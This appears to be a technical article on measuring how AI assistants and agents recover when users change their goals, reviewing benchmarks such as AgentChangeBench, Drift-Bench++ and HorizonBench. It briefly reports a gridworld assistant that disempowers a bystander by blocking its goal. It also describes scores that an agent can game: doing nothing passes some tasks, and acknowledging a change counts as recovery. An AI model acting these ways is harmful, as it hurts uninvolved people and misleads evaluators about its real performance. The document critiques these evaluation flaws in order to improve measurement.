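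In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version of the same model with a length limit on its suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Its suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent, so participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study used short competition problems and didn't test what happens when users change their minds. Stopping at decision points should still limit the damage from such a change, because the assistant will have built less on the old plan.

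Empowerment suits tasks in which helping means removing obstacles. It would probably be useless in the block-collecting game. Taking a red block there doesn't change where the leader can go, so the follower could earn its reward by keeping out of the leader's way.

### Who gains the freedom

Making one person freer can also restrict someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to serve only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been with a randomly moving assistant.

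When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27–56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of the goal. Rates near 50% are hard to interpret because the paper's definition includes any loss, and an assistant with no systematic effect could cause a small loss in about half of the layouts.

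An assistant that served the user's goal rather than the user's empowerment was often worse for the bystander. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander, the goal-based version disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment version. So the harm comes from leaving the bystander out of the objective, whether the reward is based on goals or empowerment, and a more capable assistant has more ways to cause it.

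Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's own reward fell.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a sum that gives more weight to people with less power. They measure each person's power $I_h$ in bits, so that someone who can reliably achieve any of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$, and combine the figures as

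$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, two people who can each achieve two goals give a total of 0. If one can achieve sixteen and the other only one, the total falls to −0.09, even though the plain sum of their bits doubles. The total stays below zero however much the first person gains, so the assistant can't justify trapping one person by making another more powerful. The proposal is theoretical, supported by proofs and stylized cases, and still needs tests with trained assistants.

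### Why reward alone is a poor score

A reward that works for training can still rank followers badly. In the harshest setting of the block-collecting game, a follower that takes 30 blocks and gets the colour right 45% of the time has clearly learned something, since chance is 33%. But it scores −3, while a follower that does nothing scores zero. The generous setting has the opposite fault, because it can rank random collecting above accurate collecting. A follower that takes 30 random blocks earns 20 points on average, while one that takes only five blocks and gets the colour right 90% of the time earns 17.5.

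Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a selector to decide which of a language model's answers to release, using a score that penalized mistakes and gave zero for abstaining. On one set of questions, the selector released 30.9% of the answers instead of 20.2%, and the error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another set, it beat an earlier filter but still scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. They therefore report how often the system answers and how often those answers are wrong, as well as the combined score.

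A simple success rate can have the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct response to some requests is to leave the database unchanged.

For a follower in the block-collecting game, the equivalent figures are the number of blocks it takes and the share that are the right colour. If an evaluator also wants a single score, the best choice with three equally common colours is 2 points for a goal block and −1 for a wrong one, whatever rewards the follower trained with. Under this rule, a follower scores zero if it takes nothing and averages zero if it takes blocks without watching the leader, so a score reliably above zero means it has used information about the goal. The pair's total also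 matters, because a follower can score well by taking blocks the leader was about to reach.

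## Measuring recovery when the goal changes during a task

An average score over a whole episode can hide how an assistant handled a change of goal. An assistant that performs perfectly except for ten steps spent on the old goal can have the same average as one that switches immediately but performs slightly worse throughout. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to align the results with the moment the goal changed.

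### Measures for any environment

A performance curve does this directly. If the goal changes $N$ times across the test episodes, at steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the average reward $k$ steps after a change is

$$\bar r(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{\tau_i + k}.$$

Negative values of $k$ cover the steps before the change. The curve shows how far performance drops and how long it takes to return to its earlier level. If the goal changes again before $k$ steps have passed, the evaluator should leave the earlier change out of the average from then on and divide by the number of changes that remain. At *ColorGrid*'s rate of one change every 48 steps or so, only 43% of changes would still be in the average after 40 steps, so the end of the curve would be noisier than the start.

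Recovery time gives each change a single number:

$$T_i = \min\{k \ge 0 : \text{the assistant responds correctly at step } \tau_i + k\}.$$

Measuring recovery requires a rule for what counts as a correct response. In a game with three colours, a follower that picks blocks at random has a one-in-three chance of taking the right colour next, but only a 4% chance of doing so three times in a row. The result also depends on when timing starts. In *ColorGrid*, the leader needs about three and a half steps to reach its next block, and until then the follower has nothing to respond to. Timing from the leader's first revealing move measures only how long the follower takes to respond, while timing from the goal change measures how long the person goes without the right help.

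Some assistants never recover, which makes $T_i$ infinite and the average meaningless. Dropping those cases flatters the assistant, because only its successes remain. It's better to report the share of all changes from which it recovered within $k$ steps:

$$F(k) = \frac{\text{number of changes with } T_i \le k}{N}.$$

An assistant can also identify the new goal well before it acts usefully on it. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) study a robot that helps someone cook one of up to 30 recipes while the person switches recipes unannounced. They measure how quickly the robot settles on the correct new recipe and how long the task takes. A robot could identify the recipe immediately and still finish late because it was across the kitchen holding the wrong ingredient.

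A fast recovery is of little use if the assistant also abandons goals that haven't changed. The false-update rate is the number of times it does this divided by the number of steps where the goal stays the same. In a conversation, the equivalent is the share of unchanged requests that the assistant treats as changed.

Dynamic regret combines these errors into one cost. It is the reward lost against an agent that always knows the current goal:

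$$R_{\text{dyn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right),$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is the informed agent's reward at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the assistant's.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the goal is red for the first 50 and blue for the rest. At each step, the follower earns 1 point if it serves the current goal and loses 1 if it serves the other colour. The informed agent scores 100.

| Follower | Recovery time | False updates | Reward | Dynamic regret |
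|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: switches after 6 steps and never wavers | 6 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| Jumpy: switches after 2 steps, but also leaves the right colour four times for 3 steps each | 2 | 4 | 72 | 28 |
| Stubborn: always serves red | Never | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The jumpy follower has the shortest recovery time but loses more than twice as many points as the patient follower. The stubborn follower makes no false updates.

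Researchers more often use static regret, which compares an agent with the best single choice for the whole episode. Using it here would be a mistake because serving one colour throughout earns 0 points, which would give the stubborn follower a static regret of zero.

Some dynamic regret is unavoidable when the goal is hidden, because the informed agent switches before any evidence of the change exists. If the leader's behaviour reveals the new colour only after three steps, even an ideal observer loses 6 points, half of the patient follower's total. It therefore helps to run a second comparison agent that infers the goal well from watching the leader, like the hand-written follower in *ColorGrid*. In most games, the agents' moves also change what is available later, so the evaluator should compare total scores from episodes with the same starting conditions and goal changes, rather than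 rewards at each step.

An evaluator can compare a language model's performance in a changing conversation with its performance when it receives the final request in a single message. *When Users Change Their Minds* makes this comparison with eight models, which completely solved significantly fewer tasks when they had to recover the request from the conversation. In a set of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as more information in the conversations was replaced or withdrawn. On another set, the average rose from 0.367 to 0.467 when the model wrote down the requirements still in force before answering.

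*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses conversations of up to seven turns, in which the user adds details, revises them and switches to a different function. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of four models, including GPT-5.5, fell steadily as the number of each kind of step grew. But adding a detail only narrows a request, so part of the accuracy gap between a single message and a whole conversation comes from assembling a request from pieces, which is hard even when the user doesn't change their mind.

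### Swapping a partner halfway through

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) shows what a performance curve can reveal about a cooking agent called TALENTS. The agent plays a harder version of *Overcooked*, with two recipes, order timers and bonuses for fast delivery. Episodes last 2,400 steps, several times longer than usual, which leaves time to adapt within a game.

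TALENTS first learns from recorded games between other agents and sorts their behaviour into clusters, such as 11 in one kitchen. During play, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS keeps a weight $w_c$ for each cluster $c$ and responds to the partner as if it belonged to the cluster with the highest weight. After every step, it updates the weights in two stages:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

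Here $\ell_c$ is the cluster's prediction error, $\eta$ sets how strongly errors affect the weights, and $K$ is the number of clusters. The first stage shifts weight towards clusters that predict well. The second takes a share $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the clusters, so that no cluster's weight falls close to zero. This works like the built-in chance of a goal switch that keeps a robot's belief from getting stuck on an old goal.

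The experiment replaced the partner at step 1,200 with an agent that had different habits. A version of TALENTS without the sharing stage failed to update its belief about the partner and earned less reward than the full version in the second half. The paper reports the result as a curve of accumulated reward and does not give a recovery time.

The version without sharing had little chance of recovering after the partner swap. Suppose one cluster predicts the first partner better than a second cluster does, by the same margin at every step, and the second cluster has the same advantage after the swap. After 1,200 steps with the first partner, the second cluster needs another 1,200 steps to cancel the first cluster's lead, and by then the episode is over.

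The theory behind the sharing stage uses a close relative of dynamic regret. Tracking regret divides the episode into $m$ stretches of time and compares the agent with one that keeps to a single choice within each stretch:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \sum_{t \in S_j} \big(L_t(a_t) - L_t(b_j)\big).$$

Here $L_t$ gives the loss from a choice at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's choice at that step, and $b_j$ is the comparison agent's choice throughout stretch $S_j$. If each stretch matches one goal and $b_j$ is the best choice for that goal, this becomes dynamic regret with losses in place of rewards. With $N$ options and the best value of $\alpha$, the worst case grows no faster than

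$$\sqrt{T\left(m \ln N + m \ln \tfrac{T}{m}\right)}.$$

For a fixed number of switches, the average regret per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. In TALENTS, the losses are errors in predicting the partner, so this guarantee doesn't directly cover the team's score.

TALENTS sets $\alpha$ to 0.4, whereas a single swap in 2,400 steps would suggest a value closer to 1/2,400. Because 40% of the weight is redistributed at every step, evidence fades within a few steps. This favours quick recovery, but it probably also makes the agent revise its estimate of partners who haven't changed. The experiment doesn't count these false updates, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

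Another limit is that the team's goal of delivering dishes stayed the same. The partners had different preferences, because their training rewarded or penalized things like washing plates, but TALENTS scored points for delivered dishes whether or not its partner got to wash plates. The experiment therefore tests how an agent adjusts to a new way of working, which a useful assistant must also do, but not whether it responds to a change in what its partner wants.

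### Counting an acknowledgement as recovery

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures recovery in conversations with customer-service agents. It has 315 tasks (50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail). Each task lists the user's goals in order, such as checking transactions and then disputing one. A simulated user moves to the next goal after a helpful reply, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks if there is anything else. The user often announces the change.

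For each goal change, a language model reads the transcript and counts the turns until three events: the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. If the user changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5. The separate counts show whether an agent was slow to notice the change or noticed it and then struggled.

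The headline recovery rate discards most of it. A change counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the user to a human. An agent that says it will look into the dispute and never files it has still recovered. These are the results for two models on the new airline tasks:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Goal changes | 90 | 101 |
| Recovered | 92.2% | 79.2% |
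| Transferred to a human | 7.8% | 19.8% |
| Task success | 59.5% | 69.9% |

GPT-4o recovered more often but did worse on the tasks. Transfers to a human explain almost all of the difference in recovery. Every change that GPT-4o didn't transfer counted as recovered, as did all but one of the changes that Claude didn't transfer. In all 14 sets of results that include recovery figures for the three main models, the recovery and transfer rates add up to 96–100%. The agents nearly always acknowledged a change the user announced, so the recovery rate mostly measures how rarely they transferred to a human.

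Transferring a user to a human can be the right choice. In a published example, GPT-4o unlocks a user's card, gets an error when it tries to file a dispute, and then receives a question about wire-transfer limits that none of its tools can answer. It transfers the user to a human, which the rule counts as a failure to recover.

The same example shows that a new goal on the list isn't always a change of mind. The user's opening message asks the agent to unlock the card and then file the dispute, so the second goal is there from the start and doesn't replace the first. Working through a list of requests takes some flexibility, but it doesn't test whether an agent drops an outdated preference.

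Task success combines scores for correct actions (45%), behaviour that follows the rules (30%) and passing on the required information (25%), so it isn't a simple pass rate either. Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on all three parts. Rana and colleagues also measured repeated effort. On the new retail tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant, even though its recovery rate was 88%. Both models are now old, so the figures are useful for judging the measure rather than for choosing an assistant.

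### Silent changes and limited patience

In Drift-Bench++, from September 2026, the goal changes without an announcement. Zhang and colleagues built it from an online shopping test called WebShop and from retail and airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It has 1,780 shopping cases, 555 retail cases and 208 airline cases.

Each user's intent is a set of requirements, such as wide-leg black jeans in size 3X-Large for under $20. The user can add a requirement, drop one, change its value or move to a different task. The software checks that every new intent leads to a task it can execute and score. The user doesn't announce the change, but their later answers reflect it, and the scoring program judges the agent's success against the new intent.

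The agent can ask only a limited number of questions because the default user starts with 10 units of patience. Each question uses 2 units and each rejected answer uses 4, while searches and other tool calls use none. The agent can therefore ask five questions, or ask three and recover from one rejection. When too little patience remains for another exchange, the agent has to submit its best answer.

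Changes can happen on a schedule or in response to a question. The default user has one scheduled opportunity to change their mind, at the agent's first question or submission, and does so 60% of the time. A question about a requirement that could change also has a 20% chance of prompting the user to reconsider. This uses up the scheduled opportunity, so an agent can't cause extra changes by asking more questions.

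That caps the number of changes but doesn't quite equalize the risk. If the rules work as described, an agent whose first question touches on such a requirement faces a change with a probability of

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68,$$

compared with 0.60 for an agent that submits an answer without asking. The agent that asks has a slightly harder test.

The timing also makes some errors unavoidable. When an agent submits an answer, any goal change that is due takes effect before the program judges the answer. The agent can therefore lose 4 units of patience for missing a change that happened as it submitted. The default user hints at what was wrong only 30% of the time.

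Zhang and colleagues use three measures of how well an agent follows these changes. All three consider only changes that alter the correct answer.

| Measure | What it reports | Conversations it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Staleness | Share of final answers that would have been right before the last change | Failures |
| Reaction | Average number of turns from the last change to an accepted answer | Successes |
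| Post-shift Success | Average task score | All |

### How conditional measures mislead

Staleness and Reaction can both make a poor agent look good, because the agent's results determine which conversations each metric includes. The WebShop results show this. Every agent in this comparison runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Agent | Reaction (turns) | Staleness | Success after a change | Success overall |
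|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | 4.23 | 9.7% | 45.9% | 52.5% |
| Belief Graph | 4.75 | 4.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% |
| Just Ask | 8.62 | 8.4% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 10.09 | 8.1% | 53.3% | 58.0% |

No Ask never asks the user questions, and Just Ask asks whenever the request seems unclear. Belief Graph keeps a map of the uncertain parts of the request and asks about the most important one. Self-Evolving Playbook records the user's current requirements, checks its answer against them, and keeps notes on which kinds of question worked in earlier conversations.

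The agent that never asks has the best Reaction score of the four. To see how this can happen, suppose agent A recovers from 40 of 100 changes, all easy, in 4 turns each. Agent B recovers from the same 40 just as quickly and from another 20 in 16 turns each. B does at least as well as A on every change, but its average Reaction is 8 turns, compared with 4 for A. If each failure counts as 40 turns, the limit for a conversation in Drift-Bench++, the averages become 25.6 turns for A and 20.8 for B, which puts B ahead.

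Some of No Ask's speed may also be due to luck. Two intents can share acceptable products even when their full sets of correct answers differ. If the user changes their mind and the agent's original choice still qualifies, the program can accept it at once, and the agent gets a very short Reaction without noticing the change.

Staleness measures how often an agent's failures match the user's old intent. Belief Graph has the lowest staleness of the 11 agents tested on WebShop, but also the lowest success rate. Low staleness doesn't show that an agent has adapted, because an agent that buys something the user never wanted will also score low.

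The retail tasks make the problem easier to see, because the agent either completes the task or doesn't. Multiplying staleness by the failure rate gives the approximate share of all changes that ended with an outdated answer:

| Agent and model | Staleness | Success after a change | Outdated answer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.6% | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Self-Evolving Playbook, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.9% | 61% | 29% | 10% |
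| Self-Evolving Playbook, GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 74% | 20% | 6% |

Staleness rises from row to row even though outdated answers become less than half as common. This happens because the better agents have eliminated most of their other errors, so outdated answers make up a larger share of their remaining failures. The last two columns are much better measures of the agents than staleness is.

Zhang and colleagues call Post-shift Success unconditional and recommend reading Reaction alongside it. Post-shift Success includes both successes and failures, but only from conversations where a change took place, and whether one takes place can depend on the agent. For example, the Dependent user, one of the simulated personalities, starts with 12 units of patience, and scheduled changes become possible only when its patience has fallen to 66% and then 33%. These changes therefore happen in conversations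 that are already running long, which are probably the harder ones.

The results fit this explanation. On retail tasks with Dependent users, Self-Evolving Playbook succeeded 78% of the time overall but only 34% after a change. With the default user, whose change can come at the first exchange, the figures were 71% and 61%. The 34% alone is not enough to conclude that Dependent users' changes are harder to follow.

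The main results also lack a measure of false updates. Some changes in Drift-Bench++ leave the correct answer the same, and Zhang and colleagues included them so that agents couldn't assume every change makes the old answer wrong. Their software records when an agent overreacts to such a change, but they leave this out of the main report. An agent that discards good answers too readily loses points only if doing so lowers its overall success.

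### Switching the changes off

To see how much difficulty the changes add, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the changes switched off. Each cell shows success without changes, then with them:

| Environment | No Ask | Just Ask | Self-Evolving Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 61.6% → 52.5% | 62.5% → 54.8% | 62.7% → 58.0% |
| Retail | 73.4% → 49.9% | 86.9% → 67.6% | 86.4% → 71.4% |
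| Airline | 56.9% → 46.6% | 62.5% → 55.3% | 63.1% → 59.5% |

Just Ask and Self-Evolving Playbook score within a point of each other in every environment when the goal stays fixed, but Self-Evolving Playbook leads by about three to four points when the goal changes. This is good evidence that tracking changes is partly separate from the ability to clear up a vague request, since a test with fixed goals would have rated the two agents about equal.

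These averages understate how much a change lowers success because many conversations don't contain one. No Ask's default user changes their mind in about 60% of conversations, so a loss of 9.1 points across all WebShop conversations amounts to roughly 15 points per change. The success rates give nearly the same figure, falling from 61.6% without changes to 45.9% after a change. On retail tasks, both calculations give a loss of about 40 points.

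Goal changes also affect how agents succeed. On retail tasks, Self-Evolving Playbook obtained all of the user's hidden requirements in 83% of conversations without changes and in 50% with them. When the goal changed, more of its successes came from correctly guessing something the user hadn't told it.

The airline results are less clear. Self-Evolving Playbook lost the fewest points overall, but after a change it succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for Just Ask. With only 208 airline cases and wide variation between runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

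### Changes in real conversations

Designers decide how often simulated users change their minds, so the success rates above don't measure how common the problem is with real users. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from an unnamed commercial agent platform, each with at least two messages from the user. Two language models from different families judged whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment between the request and what the user wanted.

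The 23.7% figure is not the rate at which people change their minds, because it also includes users who were vague, left something out or started from a false assumption, and it excludes every session on which the judges disagreed. The judges could detect a change only if the user mentioned it. A user who silently settled for the wrong result would look satisfied, so the figure could miss the changes that Drift-Bench++ simulates.

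The sessions support the benchmark's categories. All four kinds of change appeared in them, as did all four families of miscommunication. Misaligned sessions also needed more tool calls and received lower scores for work quality. This doesn't prove the misalignment caused the extra work, because difficult tasks could cause both. The platform's data are private, so other researchers can't check the judgements.

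### The smallest useful set of measures

Four figures cover the errors described above, as long as each comes with the number of changes or unchanged stretches behind it.

1. **Success after a change.** The average should cover every episode in which the evaluator scheduled a change, including those the assistant finished before the change arrived. Otherwise, the assistant's own speed decides which episodes count. In a game with a well-defined reward, dynamic regret can take its place.
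2. **Recovery within a fixed number of steps or turns.** Failures stay in the total. Recovery should mean a correct action or outcome, since an acknowledgement costs the assistant nothing.
3. **Outdated answers as a share of all changes.** An answer belongs here if it fits the old goal and not the new one. HorizonBench looks for a similar error across months of conversation.
4. **False updates when the goal stays the same.** Without this figure, an assistant can get a fast recovery time by constantly changing course.

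## Testing for outdated preferences across months of conversation

Logs of real conversations don't show when or why someone's preferences changed. If a user who once enjoyed long stories now accepts a short list without complaint, they may now prefer lists, or they may be in a hurry. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in HorizonBench by scripting the changes before generating six months of conversation. The figures here come from the November 2026 version.

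### Writing the change before the conversation

The generator keeps a record of each simulated user's background, social circle, past events and current preferences. Related preferences are linked, so a new diet can change which restaurants the user likes, and that can change how they plan evenings out. The generator repeatedly picks an event that fits the user's life so far. Some events change several preferences at once, and the record includes which event caused each change.

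A language model then writes the conversations. When an event changes a preference, the user mentions the event to the assistant but not the new preference. The program also stores the date the user last expressed each preference, and a change doesn't reset that date. Once 30 days have passed since that date, the program can build a test question about the preference.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes its vivid stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award and she announces a run for city council. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for a confidence boost. The model under test must choose one of five replies. One tells a stirring story, which matches her old preference. The correct one gives her a three-step plan.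 The others offer questions to reflect on, quick tips or general comfort. All five suit the situation, so the model needs to know her current preference to choose correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated the lives of 120 users. An average history has about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Li and colleagues compare this to a 400-page book for every question. They gave each of 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only the ones that all five got wrong, which left 4,245. Of these, 2,484 concern a preference that changed and 1,761 concern one that didn't.

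### How often real preferences shift

To make the rate of change realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In every survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences about things such as spicy food, crowds and competitive environments. They also described a new event they expected within the next two weeks, chose six preferences relevant to it and rated those too. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six preferences again.

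The main estimate uses 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings. An event counts as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this rule, 17.5% of the events changed someone's preferences.

The percentage would be 45.7% if the threshold were a two-point move, and 6.6% if it were four points. The percentage also doesn't show that the events caused the shifts, since people often answer the same question differently for no lasting reason, as Keswani and colleagues found with kidney allocation. The estimate leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, but those could serve as a comparison. If ratings shift just as often when events don't take place, the events aren't causing the shifts.

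The participants were also unusual. Almost all were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Their events were ones they could foresee two weeks ahead, unlike a restaurant fire. The study therefore gives the generator a plausible rate of change, but it can't show that real people would change in the particular ways the generator's users do.

### Retrieving a preference and updating it

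An assistant retrieves a preference by finding the relevant evidence in the conversation history, and updates it by working out that later evidence overrides what it found. Better search can't replace updating, because even the last thing a user like Mei Ling said about her taste in pep talks may no longer hold.

Li and colleagues use two measures to look for failures of updating. The distractor rate covers questions about changed preferences:

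$$D = \frac{\text{wrong answers that match the old preference}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

Each question has four wrong options, so evenly spread errors would give 25%. The second measure is the gap between the two kinds of question:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on changed preferences} - \text{accuracy on unchanged preferences}.$$

A negative gap means that the model does worse when the preference has changed. These are the results for five of the 25 models, with gaps calculated before rounding:

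| Model | All questions | Changed | Unchanged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45.1% | 44.4% | 46.2% | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% | −6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% | −3.2 |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% | −2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models. Every model did worse on changed preferences, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from 1.1 to 4.2 points. The average distractor rate was 29.2%, with an interval of 26.9–31.4%.

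The effect is small by both measures. The models got about 75% of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so a distractor rate of 29.2% means that roughly 22% of their answers matched the old preference. Evenly spread errors would have produced about 19%. The excess is around three answers in a hundred, close to the size of the gap, so most of the models' errors on this test have some other cause.

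### Where the low scores come from

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing. A tendency to choose the old preference can't be the main reason, because GPT-5 and several others also scored below 20% on unchanged preferences, where no option is outdated.

The filter is a more likely explanation. It removed every question that any of the five models answered correctly without the full history. A model that makes little use of the history and favors the same replies as those five will therefore keep choosing wrong answers. When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter so that only three of the five models had to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. GPT-5's score doubled, from 10.7% on one of the strictly filtered sets to 21.5%. So the overall scores depend as much on how the questions were chosen as on the models.

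Four of the filter models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the 25 tested, which puts them at a disadvantage. This doesn't explain the pattern, because the other 21 models all had a negative gap and a distractor rate above 25%.

A more serious problem appears when the results are split by the model that wrote the conversations:

| Conversations written by | Distractor rate | Gap (points) | Share of all questions |
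|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | −2.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | −2.8 | 25% |
| o3 | 38.2% | −2.9 | 23% |

Almost all of the excess in the distractor rate comes from the o3 questions, which make up less than a quarter of the test. On the rest, the 25 models chose the old preference about as often as any other wrong answer. Something in o3's writing may make models more likely to choose the outdated reply. The gap between questions about changed preferences and other questions is steadier, but it could also arise if the questions about changed preferences are harder for other reasons.

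Li and colleagues also rewrote users' messages to make their preferences more or less explicit. The gap was 1.8 points when users stated their preferences clearly and 3.6 when they only hinted at them. But this experiment used the o3 questions, so it can't show whether the distractor rate would rise elsewhere.

### Whether the answer key is right

It would be unfair to mark a model down for missing a change that people wouldn't infer either. Li and colleagues therefore showed three annotators the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said about the life event for 60 of the questions, and asked them to pick the user's new preference from five options. A majority chose the designated answer in 86.7% of cases, and all three chose it in 70%. When the event was the only evidence of the change, a majority chose the designated answer in 83.3% of cases.

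With only 60 questions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 93%. The annotators also had an easier task than the models. They knew which preference was in question and read a few messages instead of a book-length conversation, and seeing an old preference beside a dramatic event must have suggested that something had changed. Their agreement supports the answer key, but it doesn't show how well people would do on the test itself.

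Disputed answers don't explain the models' low scores. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the key, the 25 models averaged 29.9%, and their distractor rate was 29.8%.

The wording of the replies is another source of error. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest models in the paper, read replies from 1,000 questions one at a time and tried to name the preference each expressed. Both matched the generator's record about 82% of the time. Evidently, either some replies don't make their preference clear or these models can't recognize it.

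### What one added sentence changes

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which models answered the same questions with different inputs, so differences between questions can't affect the comparison. Li and colleagues chose 200 questions about changed preferences whose histories include both the old preference and the life event. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the full history, then only the conversations relevant to the preference, then those conversations plus one sentence in which the user states the change. In a fourth version, each model read the relevant earlier conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes and answered from the notes. The researchers told it to record any preference that had changed, and why.

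Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the share of all answers that matched the old preference:

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, about 117,000 tokens | 28.5% / 29.5% | 63.5% / 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens | 27.0% / 38.0% | 58.0% / 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% / 24.5% | 69.0% / 17.0% |
| The model's own notes | 21.5% / 35.0% | 42.0% / 31.5% |

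Comparing the first two rows tests whether retrieval limited the models' performance. Giving the models the right conversations removes nearly all of the searching, but neither model improved, so long histories didn't limit their performance on these questions.

In the third row, which tests updating, adding a sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. In 109 of the questions, the life event was the only evidence that the preference had changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% on those questions without the added sentence, no better than guessing among five options, and 46.8% with it. The gains were also large on the questions written by Gemini 3 Flash, at 24 and 16 points, so the effect isn't specific to o3's writing.

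An added sentence could raise accuracy for reasons other than its meaning. It might share words with the correct reply or draw attention to the event. Li and colleagues tested both explanations on 195 of the questions. A paraphrase that avoided the key words still raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 16.9 points, while a remark about clearing out an email inbox after the event made no difference. These results indicate that the information in the added sentence mattered for GPT-6 Astra.

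Gemini 4 Argon's result is less clear. The remark about the inbox raised its accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly half the gain from the true statement on the same questions. The paraphrase raised it only two points more than the inbox remark did. Some of the 11-point gain probably came from a second mention of the event.

GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong even when the user had stated the new preference a few pages earlier. It failed either to act on the preference or to recognize which reply fit it. Unclear replies account for some of these errors, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 20 points higher with the same replies.

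Both models did worse with notes. Gemini 4 Argon scored 16 points lower than when it read the conversations directly, and it chose the old preference more often. A note-taker has to decide what matters before it knows the question. If it writes down that the user likes stories but leaves out the council campaign, it can't correct the mistake later.

These comparisons are more reliable than the averages over 25 models. GPT-6 Astra often fails to infer a new preference from a life event, even with the relevant conversations in front of it. Gemini 4 Argon fails much less often, and its 63.5% may be close to the highest score the test can measure. If the annotators' 87% and the 82% for clear replies are independent, only about 71% of questions have both an agreed answer and a reply that plainly expresses it. This rough estimate suggests that HorizonBench may soon be unable to distinguish the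 strongest models.

### Preferences that stay fixed

Two other tests keep the user's preference fixed, so they measure whether an assistant can retrieve and use a preference but not whether it can update one. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, each in three forms. A user might say that they don't like jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, ask what to do in New Orleans, a question whose standard answer would go against that preference.

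Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, followed a directly stated preference 62–80% of the time when the request came almost immediately afterward. After about 3,000 tokens of other conversation, they followed it only 10–17% of the time. On restaurant requests at that distance, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 7% to 98% when the prompt included a reminder to consider the user's preferences. The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so GPT-4o could already retrieve it but wasn't using it unprompted. Over 103,000 tokens, the same reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 5% to 23%, which looks more like a failure of retrieval.

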